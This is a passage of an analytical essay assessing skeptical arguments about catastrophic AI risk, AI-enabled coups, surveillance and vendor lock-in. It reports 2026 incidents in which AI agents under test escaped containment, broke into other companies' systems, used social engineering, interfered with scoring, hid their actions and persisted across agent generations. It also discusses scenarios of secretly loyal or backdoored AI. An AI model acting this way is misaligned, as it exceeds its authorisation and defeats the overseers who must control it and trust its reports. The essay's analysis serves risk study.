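The asteroid was already on course either to hit the Earth or to miss it, and the astronomers' 2% reflected only what they didn't yet know. Narayanan and Kapoor call this *epistemic* uncertainty. They contrast it with an analyst's estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, which mostly reflects the unpredictability of future events. They call this *stochastic* uncertainty, and further observation is unlikely to remove it.

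They put catastrophic misalignment in the epistemic category because it depends on assumptions about AI systems that may turn out to be false.

Alexander thinks the distinction is incoherent. Someone who knew everything would put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100% as well. Real forecasters disagree widely about it. On the prediction site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Some of the uncertainty about war comes from existing facts that forecasters don't know, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon. Alexander admits that AI is the harder case but considers this a difference of degree.

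He seems right that the categories mix. Researchers could discover whether a particular training method produces models with hidden goals, much as astronomers discovered the path of YR4. But which systems companies will connect those models to in 2032 depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

Alexander also argues that, even if the distinction made sense, it would be dangerous to set speculative risks aside. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate over the new coronavirus. One extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other thought the very bad scenarios were unlikely, even if its members couldn't say exactly why. Alexander says people should have acted on their best guess, because by the time they were certain it might be too late. He says Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar mistake when they respond to deep uncertainty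 by acting as if AI were safe.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who dismisses a risk because it is speculative. It is less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who, as Alexander acknowledges, don't explicitly tell policymakers to ignore the risk. They make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy, and in their own example, astronomers responded to a 2% chance of an impact by taking more measurements. They also say that better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure would protect people against misaligned AI as well as criminals.

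Skeptics who expect the danger in fifty or a hundred years have a better reason to wait, but Alexander doesn't think distance alone justifies waiting either. He mentions antibiotic resistance and the US federal debt as problems that earlier generations could have reduced at the start. He accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, and asks only for basic, common-sense steps against the worst ones.

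### Harm before anyone adopts the system

A capable AI model can do harm before it is sold if the barriers around it are weak. Labs run their models on real computers long before selling them, and during testing a model may have tools, run programs and share a network with other systems. This is an objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in their 2025 guide, that benefits and risks arise when AI is "deployed, not when it is developed".

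The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was an example of this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models under test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The company says that a research model used only internally was mainly responsible, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

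Anthropic had incidents too. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that agents from both companies had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into other companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated three incidents at Level 2 on its loss-of-control scale. In one, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) during a test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. The paper stresses that nobody had specifically authorized the agents' actions.

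These incidents met some of the four conditions for a catastrophe much more fully than others. The agents clearly had some ability, since they broke into real systems. Their access to power is a particular problem for skeptics who rely on slow diffusion, because the agents took that access without anyone granting it, and the model most responsible had never been offered for sale.

The evidence on goals is more mixed. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of OpenAI's tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some tried to interfere with the scoring or hide what they were doing. This went against their developer's intent, but the agents still seem to have been trying to do well on a test. Semafor's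 *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that they passed their work on to two later generations of agents, which operated undetected for weeks. That is more persistence than one might expect from a software glitch, but it is still far from a model having a settled aim of its own that it carries from one job to the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed a harmless version of this behavior in 2025. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle one area and hit the same targets for points, and never headed for the finish line. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that agents built to maximize a single score would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. Regardless of how OpenAI trained its agents, they pursued their score in a similar way and were effective enough to break into another company.

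Oversight failed for weeks, but it didn't fail completely. People found out, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic.

### How skeptics responded to the incidents

Some skeptics saw the story mainly as marketing for OpenAI. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, published in July, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun said OpenAI wanted people to infer that its technology was powerful and worth investing in. He may well be right about the motive, but in August two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a review that confirmed the agents had coordinated and evaded their constraints. OpenAI's interest in publicity is therefore not a reason to dismiss the incident.

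Others objected mainly to the language. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, attacked a viral post about "secret AI civilizations" rising and falling inside OpenAI. He quoted Anil Seth, who writes about AI and consciousness and who called the post dangerously misleading but agreed that the agents had done unexpected bad things and that labs needed to massively improve their testing and containment. One can reject the talk of civilizations and still conclude that OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents.

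Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that calling agents "misaligned" or "rogue" draws attention away from the managers who decided how to build and run the test. An investigation that studies only the model's behavior, they say, may give the company a defense. This is a good point about blame, but it doesn't show that the agents were aligned. Even when a company is responsible for the harm its agents cause, people still need to know how those agents are likely to behave.

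Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with the security experts who say OpenAI neglected known precautions that would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also agree with the AI safety community that preventing further incidents is urgent. They admit that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

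They still think an extra dollar does more good spent on control than on alignment. They also reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, and prefer to identify specific dangers and defend against each. They consider cyberattacks the urgent danger because agents can carry them out on their own.

They argue that one part of their original view has held up well. They had expected dangerous behavior to develop gradually, and people did discover these agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is real evidence against the idea that the first sign of trouble would be a takeover. It is weaker evidence about deception, because any agent that was good at hiding would not have been detected.

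Their position on control has changed more than their list of concessions suggests. In 2025 they said control didn't seem particularly hard. Now they say that controlling AI agents isn't a solved problem, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment. They call for new research, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do.

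A skeptic can accept all this and still think a catastrophe unlikely, but that judgment now assumes that companies and governments will do much work they haven't yet done. It therefore can't justify leaving that work undone. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is an open question whether the companies will change their behavior, and they see the answer as a test of how useful their framework is.

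## Do they also justify dismissing an AI-enabled seizure of power?

Skeptics argue against catastrophic misalignment by saying that people can keep AI under control. That argument doesn't justify dismissing an AI-enabled seizure of power, because people plotting one also want AI that obeys them. Good control could even make a seizure of power easier.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how such a seizure might happen. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do their work, a would-be ruler wouldn't need their cooperation.

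The paper is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots. It says AI would need abilities far beyond those of April 2025 before it notably raised the risk of a coup. Anyone confident that AI will never come close has good reason to dismiss most of the paper's argument. But some routes to a coup don't need every ability on that list, and some need far fewer institutions to adopt AI than others.

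### An army that obeys one person

In one of the paper's scenarios, a military facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first when the two conflict. Later he gives an illegal order that helps him take power, and the robots carry it out.

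Nobody in this scenario has to plan a coup in advance. The head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army, and the threat of war makes everyone hurry. It is also hard to specify what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. When the paper came out, military AI avoided this problem because it only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. Forethought wants fully autonomous systems to refuse some orders, even when a commander insists they are legal, but expects that people may not trust machines to make that judgment.

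This route may require less capable AI than the paper's general description suggests. A robot soldier has to move through a city and fight people who fight back, which is difficult, but it doesn't have to be a better strategist than a general. A ceiling on large language models wouldn't rule out this route either. Newport himself distinguishes those models from the systems that drive cars, and the software that steers a military robot might have just as little to do with them. A skeptic would have to expect robotics to stall as well to rule it out.

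Slow diffusion delays the danger, since the state has to deploy the robots before anyone can misuse them. But a seizure of power doesn't require one company to be far ahead of the others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says a head of state could buy personally loyal systems from several competing firms. The failure would be political, because the government's checks were already weakening and the companies didn't act together to refuse to sell them.

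A leader could also replace civil servants with loyal AI. Doing this across a whole government would take a long time if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organizations change slowly. But an electoral commission is small, and a president who replaced its staff with loyal AI would remove an important check without automating any other part of the state.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the institution that bought it. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. He could order the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would make its successors loyal to him too. Once the company supplied the military, he could tell the military's systems to take over.

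Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But according to the paper, this kind of deception is basic and easy to discover. Training it into a prominent model also takes so much technical work that an executive would struggle to do it unnoticed. Doing so secretly becomes much easier once AI does the research, because fewer human engineers are around to object or talk to a journalist.

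A capability ceiling is therefore a strong reason to doubt this route. If AI can't take over most AI research, the executive still needs human accomplices. Steady progress across several companies would also make it harder, because one company's models could be used to inspect another's. The paper's main concern is a company so far ahead that only its own AI is good enough to inspect its products. Someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will take off has less reason to expect that kind of lead.

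Slow diffusion gives less protection. It delays the final step, when the military starts using the systems, but the earlier steps all happen inside one company before it has sold anything. A cautious buyer would have more time to run tests, but that helps only if the tests can find a loyalty that several generations of AI have worked to hide.

### Abilities that nobody else has

A few executives or officials might have much stronger AI than everyone else. Companies already use new models internally before the public gets them, and a chief executive could demand access without the usual restrictions or monitoring. Low expectations of AI are a much better reason to dismiss some of the things these people could do with it than others.

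In the paper's most dramatic scenario, a chief executive seizes power without the state's own army having to adopt AI. The company first automates its own research and then physical work. It replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, which neutralize key officials and patrol the capital.

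Hadshar says this scenario depends entirely on a very large intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of recursive self-improvement. A capability ceiling would prevent one. Slow diffusion would also be a serious obstacle, even though the attack comes from a single company. Much of the company's money presumably comes from customers who have adopted its products, and the factories have to be built in the physical world, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slow. Someone who accepts their account can reasonably dismiss this scenario.

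Someone could also try to seize power by hacking a military's autonomous weapons and turning them on the government. OpenAI's agents showed in 2026 that AI can break into another company's computers, but Forethought says existing weapons aren't autonomous or widespread enough for this kind of takeover.

A less spectacular scenario requires much less of AI. The soldiers are still human, but most military personnel use the same AI advisor because it's better than its competitors. A handful of officers with clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools break into the advisor and make it tell all its users at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Then they secure the main government buildings before anyone organizes against them.

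This needs powerful hacking and a popular piece of software, but not robots or an economy transformed by AI. Its weak point is that officers might expose the lie with a few phone calls to the right people. Still, coups often succeed because they look inevitable, and the plotters would need the deception to last only until they controlled the buildings.

The paper also describes how leaders could use superhuman political strategy to win landslides and dismantle checks on their power. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't greatly outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion, which is a reason to doubt this scenario. But they compare AI with people who have good tools of their own. In a coup, people with the best AI might face people with much weaker AI or none, and that advantage could matter even if AI working alone never surpassed a well-equipped human team.

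### One army can change faster than an economy

These scenarios lead to the main objection to dismissing a coup on the grounds that AI will spread slowly. Even if AI spreads slowly through the whole economy, a seizure of power may need only one army, ministry or laboratory to adopt it. The Taftville mill similarly ran on electricity long before most American factories did.

Plotters may not need a whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A country could have one automated regiment guarding the presidential palace while its hospitals used outdated software and its courts still worked on paper, and its productivity statistics would look normal.

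A skeptic can reply that armies are among the slowest organizations to change, an objection Zershaaneh Qureshi raised when interviewing Hadshar for 80,000 Hours. Existing suppliers don't want to lose their contracts, procurement can be very slow, and people resist technology they don't understand. Hadshar answered that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, because the United States feared that the Nazis would build an atomic bomb first.

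The Manhattan Project is an imperfect precedent because it produced a new weapon rather than replacing the soldiers in an existing army. It also employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, so it is weak evidence of what a small group could do without other people's help. It does show that a government can move quickly on one project when it is frightened enough.

Hadshar's other answer is more persuasive. She worries more about how carefully an army checks the AI it buys than about how fast it adopts it. An army that moves slowly for years may never learn to vet AI properly, and may then rush during a crisis. She would feel safer if it moved at a medium pace throughout. This is speculation about how armies behave, and slow procurement could equally give inspectors time to learn. Still, a skeptic can't assume that every year of delay is a year of preparation. Ordinary procurement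 also offers little protection if the head of state can get around it, and the paper suggests that a leader might abuse the process to build a personal guard.

AI's unreliability seems a stronger reply. Narayanan and Kapoor say the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably slows civilian products, and that gap would be a bigger problem for a plotter. Nobody can rehearse a coup in the capital, and the robots would face crowds, soldiers loyal to the government and contradictory orders that their training may not have covered. If the robots froze or obeyed the wrong person, the plotter would probably be imprisoned or killed.

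But the plotter doesn't have to make the robots reliable alone. An army that wants them for ordinary wars will spend years doing that, and the plotter can wait until it has. The plotter may also accept failures that a hospital wouldn't, since someone willing to overthrow a government may not care much if the machines injure bystanders. Reliability problems may therefore stop protecting a country once its own military trusts the machines.

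The skeptic's best reply is that a ruler with limited AI would still depend on people. After the coup, someone has to repair the drones, run the power stations and collect taxes. Those people may not be able to stop a few battalions from seizing the capital, especially if everyone thinks the coup has already succeeded. But they can refuse to work later, and the ruler can't replace them because the machines that could do their jobs don't exist yet.

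This makes slow diffusion better protection against permanent, unchecked power than against the coup itself. In the worst outcome Forethought describes, AI replaces strikers and eventually the ruler's supporters, which would require automating much of the government and economy. With less automation, the result looks more like an ordinary dictatorship, which a general strike or revolt might still bring down. 80,000 Hours likewise says there could be a long path between seizing one institution and controlling all the important decisions about the future.

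However, the ruler might speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect laws and institutions to slow the spread of AI, and a dictator can change both. After a coup that succeeded with a small automated force, the ruler could rush to automate the police and the civil service in order to depend less on people.

### Military AI is outside Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that their forecast covers military AI. They exclude it from their discussion of arms races because it involves "classified capabilities and unique dynamics" that need a deeper analysis than they can give. They argue that nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI, because countries never raced to build reactors as they raced to build bombs. They set aside the comparison with nuclear weapons, along with military AI, which they agree is an area of concern.

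This is a reasonable limit for an essay that already covers a great deal, and it isn't an admission that armies will adopt AI quickly. But it leaves open how quickly they will, and several of the coup scenarios depend on that. Forethought expects competition between militaries to drive rapid deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect arms races between countries, but they are discussing accidents with civilian AI, where the country that cuts corners suffers most of the harm. Militaries that fear losing a war have a different reason to deploy AI quickly.

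Their evidence for slow adoption also comes from civilian life, where regulators often enforce caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. An army answers mainly to its own government, so a head of state who plans to misuse the machines may also be in charge of the people responsible for enforcing caution.

Anyone who cites *AI as Normal Technology* to dismiss a military coup is therefore relying on a prediction that isn't in the essay. The essay is more useful for doubting scenarios that require civilian industry to change first, such as the one in which a company builds a secret drone army.

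### Losing the checks without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could also become concentrated without a violent coup. In a scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favor the technology companies behind them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a few people decide foreign policy and where the country invests.

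Part of Hadshar's argument is that if AI companies supplied nearly all government revenue, leaders would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted. Governments now depend on taxes from workers, who can strike. She expects that eventually all revenue will come from AI in one way or another. She compares this to countries that depend on oil, which by her rough figures provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because it never depended on oil as heavily.

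Slow diffusion is a good answer to this worry, at least for now, because AI would have to replace most human work first. Hadshar herself expects these economic effects to come late. She also thinks that if AI takes over office work before it can do physical work, manual workers could temporarily gain bargaining power and have a chance to strengthen democratic institutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor have an even better answer if they are right that people will keep moving into tasks that AI doesn't do. Human labor would then never become worthless, and workers would keep some of their leverage however much AI spread. But slow adoption doesn't show that such tasks will remain.

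The rest of Hadshar's argument is about whether people can see what is happening. Journalists and judges may come to rely on AI to sort through more information than they can read, and the companies that build it may make it favor their interests, deliberately or not. This could happen before AI has replaced many workers, since a supreme court and a few large newsrooms are small parts of the economy. Hadshar thinks this influence may matter more in a slow-moving world, because it takes time to build up.

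There is little evidence for it. Qureshi cited research suggesting that most people still get their news from mainstream outlets and are harder to mislead than many feared. Hadshar doesn't expect those habits to last, but she agrees that better AI could also help people check facts, and that things could turn out fine. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the forces it describes and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration of power by itself.

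Hadshar makes two concessions that help the skeptic. If AI never advanced beyond its present level, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power, such as the influence large technology companies already have. If the world kept changing at its usual speed, she would be more willing to accept that human institutions could respond in time. She doesn't find business as usual plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict something close to it.

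They are less confident than she is that institutions would use the time well. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that slow regulation is a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now, and that regulators were slow to act on social media. A skeptic who relies on institutions to adapt still needs them to notice the problem.

"Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar loss of influence that doesn't require a plot. As Qureshi summarizes it, people matter less to the economy as AI does more of the work, and AI increasingly shapes the information they receive. Power may end up with many AI systems instead of a few humans. Hadshar doesn't think that difference is very important, and says she writes about human rulers mainly to keep the problem manageable. The remedies can differ, though. Inspecting military AI for secret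 loyalties could prevent a coup, but it wouldn't do much if society had gradually stopped needing people.

This requires AI to replace human labor widely, so slow diffusion delays it more than it delays any of the coups. But the process is gradual by definition, and it could take fifty years and still happen. Someone deciding what to work on this decade can reasonably put it off. To dismiss it altogether, they would need a reason to think people will remain necessary, which slow diffusion doesn't provide.

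| Route | What AI must be able to do | How widely institutions must adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers or officials loyal to one leader | Replace the people who might refuse an order | Part of one army, or a key agency |
| Secret loyalties | Do most AI research and hide its loyalty from inspectors | One AI company at first, then the military or government |
| Secret build-up of force | Automate research, weapons design and manufacturing | One company, though it needs enormous revenue and many factories |
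| Hacking autonomous weapons | Break into many military systems at once | Autonomous weapons across much of one military |
| Hijacking a military advisor | Help plotters break into a trusted system and mislead its users | One advice system that most of the military uses |
| Governments stop depending on citizens | Do most paid work | Most of the economy |
| Biased information | Filter and explain events well enough that people rely on it | Newsrooms, courts and political parties, and perhaps the wider public |
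| Gradual disempowerment | Replace human labor in most kinds of work | Most of the economy and society |

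## How far can limited AI concentrate power?

Most of the coup scenarios require AI that nobody has built yet. People who already hold power can make do with less capable AI, because they only have to keep or strengthen their position. Even if AI never improved, police could use it to find protesters, and companies could build it so deeply into other businesses that those businesses couldn't do without it.

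### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some of the best evidence comes from older AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China, mostly in the years before ChatGPT. They used news reports to collect 9,267 episodes of local unrest (protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts) between 2014 and 2020. They also found 28,023 contracts, out of nearly three million government contracts, in which police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

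Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Because restless places buy more AI, a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but which no police force controls. A statistical procedure picked out the conditions that best predicted local unrest, from 18 weather measures and their combinations with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The researchers then asked whether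 those conditions produced less unrest in places where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

> unrest = a × AI stock + b × favorable weather + c × (favorable weather × AI stock) + controls

"AI stock" is all the AI the security agencies had bought up to the previous quarter, and "favorable" means favorable to unrest. If AI suppresses unrest, c should be negative, and it was. In a prefecture with an average AI stock, a one standard deviation increase in favorable weather was associated with a 0.92 standard deviation increase in unrest. Where the AI stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase in unrest was 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. A larger stock of AI and cameras together reduced the increase by half or more, while cameras without AI had no clear effect.

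The standard errors are large enough that the true cut from AI alone could be almost nothing or close to half. The police also didn't buy AI at random, so something else about the places that bought it could explain the result. Beraja and colleagues tested some of the obvious alternative explanations. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks didn't reduce unrest in the same way, which makes it less likely that places with well-run or technologically advanced local governments were simply calmer. Taking police hiring into account barely changed the estimate.

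A ceiling on AI capabilities offers no protection here, because the technology has been capable enough for years. Slow diffusion offers little protection either. Safety concerns may hold back hospitals, but security agencies across China signed tens of thousands of AI contracts in about six years. Police may face no consequences for picking out the wrong protester, whereas a hospital that trusts a bad prediction may lose a patient and be sued.

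The purchases also helped the industry grow. Within two years of its first contract from a security agency in an area with unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and some of these were for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's demand for political control helped to develop products that others could buy.

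The researchers don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. The Chinese government was already authoritarian, so their study is about a ruler keeping power, and we can't infer from it whether the same tools would help someone take power. Even if a protest becomes a quarter less likely on a day that favors it, people can still revolt.

### What the US government can buy

The American evidence is mostly about what the government may lawfully do with AI. The Chinese study measured AI's effect on political opposition, but nobody has done the same in the United States.

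Since a 2015 change in the law, US federal agencies aren't supposed to collect Americans' data in bulk, but some buy it instead, as KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026) describes. Phone apps and web browsers record where people go and what they look at, and the brokers who sell these records to advertisers also sell them to the government. The FBI, the Defense Department and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have had contracts for tools that use phone locations. The records usually don't include names, but software can show where a phone is at night and during working hours, which is often enough to identify its owner.

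Before AI, an official had to pick a person and spend time going through their records, which limited how many people the government could watch, whatever the law allowed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in February 2026 that AI could turn purchased records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life—automatically and at massive scale." He had a stake in this, since his company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over this use of its models. But Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* that the government increasingly uses AI to analyze the data it buys.

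LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a hypothetical law-enforcement AI that combines purchased data with camera footage, intelligence and forms that people have sent to the government, such as mortgage applications. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and recommends whom to prosecute. It would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A government could then investigate its opponents and ignore its friends, and the defendants would struggle to prove in court that they were prosecuted for opposing it.

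This would only take a system that can read many dull records and connect them, not a superintelligent one. Today's models can do much of that, though a prosecutor would still have to check their work for mistakes.

Republican Senator Tom Cotton defends the FBI's data purchases, arguing that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to use it to catch child molesters and cartel leaders. His argument is reasonable for any single investigation but less convincing for data on the whole population, because advertisers who buy the same location data can't arrest anyone.

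People outside the government also can't easily tell what data it buys. In March 2026, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told the Senate that the bureau purchases commercially available information, and he declined to promise that it wouldn't buy Americans' location data. A spokesperson later told FedScoop that Patel hadn't said the FBI was buying such data, and didn't directly answer questions about audits (*Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI*). In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that Congress should make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses that data.

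Disclosure has mattered in past cases of surveillance abuse. *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant* (Ruiz, 2026) reports that the FBI made 3.4 million warrantless searches of Americans' communications in 2021 under Section 702, a law meant for spying on foreigners abroad. In 2022 the government told the program's oversight court that the bureau had misused its authority 278,000 times, including against protesters, journalists and members of Congress. Officials didn't need advanced AI to abuse their access to data. The government reported these abuses to a court, but nobody keeps a central record of the data agencies buy from brokers.

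Experts disagree about how worried to be. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, who thinks it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wants Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. In the same article, Guariglia, who studies surveillance and policing, would rather look at what the government is physically able to do, because governments tend to build the infrastructure first and find uses for it later. Daniels' reassurance also depends on what the law counts as surveillance. An article in Just Security argues that the government doesn't count the records it buys from brokers. If so, an agency could use those records to analyze the movements of millions of Americans and truthfully say that it doesn't conduct mass domestic surveillance.

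The dispute with Anthropic also tested whether an AI company can act as a check on the state. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which says a private company can't dictate how the government lawfully uses technology, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge temporarily blocked the designation in March.

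Meanwhile, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), by an OpenAI employee, expressed relief that the deal excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA for the time being and prohibited using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. But Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported that the deal didn't explicitly rule out the use of purchased data. When several companies sell similar models, one company's refusal can't stop a government from getting one.

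### When customers can't leave

Competition does protect customers, at least for now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models that perform much alike, and a business can switch between them with little trouble. In July 2026, Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argued that AI companies have a strong incentive to change this. (Akash Kapur is no relation to Sayash Kapoor.)

If several firms sell the same product, they can undercut each other to win customers until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, and Narayanan and Kapur think access to AI models is an unusually pure case of it.

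They illustrate the problem using forecasts that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover $4 trillion in five years, the industry would need profits of $800 billion a year. At a net margin of 5%, which is higher than airlines usually earn, that would require $16 trillion in annual revenue. Recovering $8 trillion over the same period would require $32 trillion in annual revenue, about a quarter of today's world output.

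Builders of earlier infrastructure ran into similar trouble. In the telecom boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and roughly $2 trillion in stock market value disappeared. But companies that sell software to businesses have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to copy them by selling finished products and services instead of plain access to a model. OpenAI already earns most of its revenue from ChatGPT, but in early 2026 Anthropic still earned most of its revenue by selling access to developers.

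Suppose an insurance company starts by paying for access to a model that it could replace in an afternoon. Then it uploads its documents and lets the supplier's agents handle claims. The agents build up a memory of how the firm works, which may not transfer to a rival's system. As employees get better at directing this particular product, they get worse at assessing claims unaided. A contract for several years, with credits paid in advance, makes leaving more expensive. By this stage, another supplier could offer an equally good model and still not win the company's business.

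Narayanan and Kapur think the most extreme version would be a "digital worker" that belongs to every team and stores the whole organization's knowledge. They suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first product of this kind from a major AI company. They write that if the organization can't move that knowledge elsewhere, the digital worker becomes an employee that "effectively cannot be fired."

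Businesses may anticipate what this forecast predicts. Before signing a contract, large customers often insist on being able to move their data. Established suppliers such as Salesforce and SAP hold much of that data, and the AI labs can't easily reach it there. OpenAI's attempt to build a marketplace around ChatGPT, the GPT store, was also unsuccessful.

A capability ceiling would make it harder for any lab to stay ahead on quality, because its rivals would catch up, including the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But a company can lock customers in with an ordinary model. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in office software that businesses already pay for, so the AI seems to cost nothing extra. Google does much the same with Gemini. If AI stopped improving, OpenAI and Anthropic might lose power while Microsoft and Google gained it.

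How much power is at stake still depends on how good AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapur expect it eventually to be as transformative as the industrial revolution, so they don't assume it will stay as it is. If digital workers never become reliable enough to do a whole job, their suppliers will compete for companies' software budgets, which are far smaller than their wage bills.

Even a very successful supplier would have an ordinary concentration of power as long as courts and regulators could control it. Mihir Kshirsagar, a Princeton colleague of Narayanan's, thinks railroads, electric utilities and telecom companies kept little of the value they created mainly because governments regulated them. If he is right, competition alone might not have been enough to limit their share, and AI customers will need a government that is willing and able to step in. A government that runs its own offices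 on the supplier's agents might find that difficult, as the council did in the invented story of Apex AI.

### More important, but not existential

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, concentration of power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarianism are "far more important" than the catastrophic risks. They reason that these harms come from people and organizations pursuing their own interests, and that AI amplifies instabilities society already has. The Industrial Revolution likewise brought harsh working conditions and exploitation, though no machine escaped human control.

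Their ranking could be right simply because they think the catastrophic risks are so small. Someone who considers catastrophic misalignment nearly impossible would rank almost any real harm above it. But the Chinese study gives them a better reason for the ranking, because the risk that governments will use AI against protesters isn't speculative in their sense.

They relate their ranking to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by uncontrollable AI, and an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can't recover. They say their concerns are closer to the accumulative kind, but that Kasirzadeh's version relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they worry about "the current path of capitalism."

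Narayanan and Kapoor offer little argument for their view that such harms are unlikely to be existential. Even if they are right, the harms could still be disastrous. If nobody could remove a dictatorship in one country for fifty years, everyone living there would be subject to an extreme concentration of power, even though humanity as a whole would recover. A skeptic who agrees that existential harm is unlikely therefore still has to ask whether limited AI could make a government impossible to remove.

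### Does lasting tyranny need weaker AI?

Some people who worry about AI-enabled tyranny argue that stable authoritarian rule needs strictly weaker AI than an AI takeover does, because a regime needs only systems that can watch everyone, help the police choose targets and perhaps operate weapons.

AI can help a ruler concentrate power without being capable of taking over itself, because the ruler already has police, prisons and tax collectors. The facial recognition systems that reduced unrest in China, for example, could never have taken over anything. But a takeover probably doesn't always require more capable AI, since a hostile AI that only wanted people out of the way wouldn't have to govern them.

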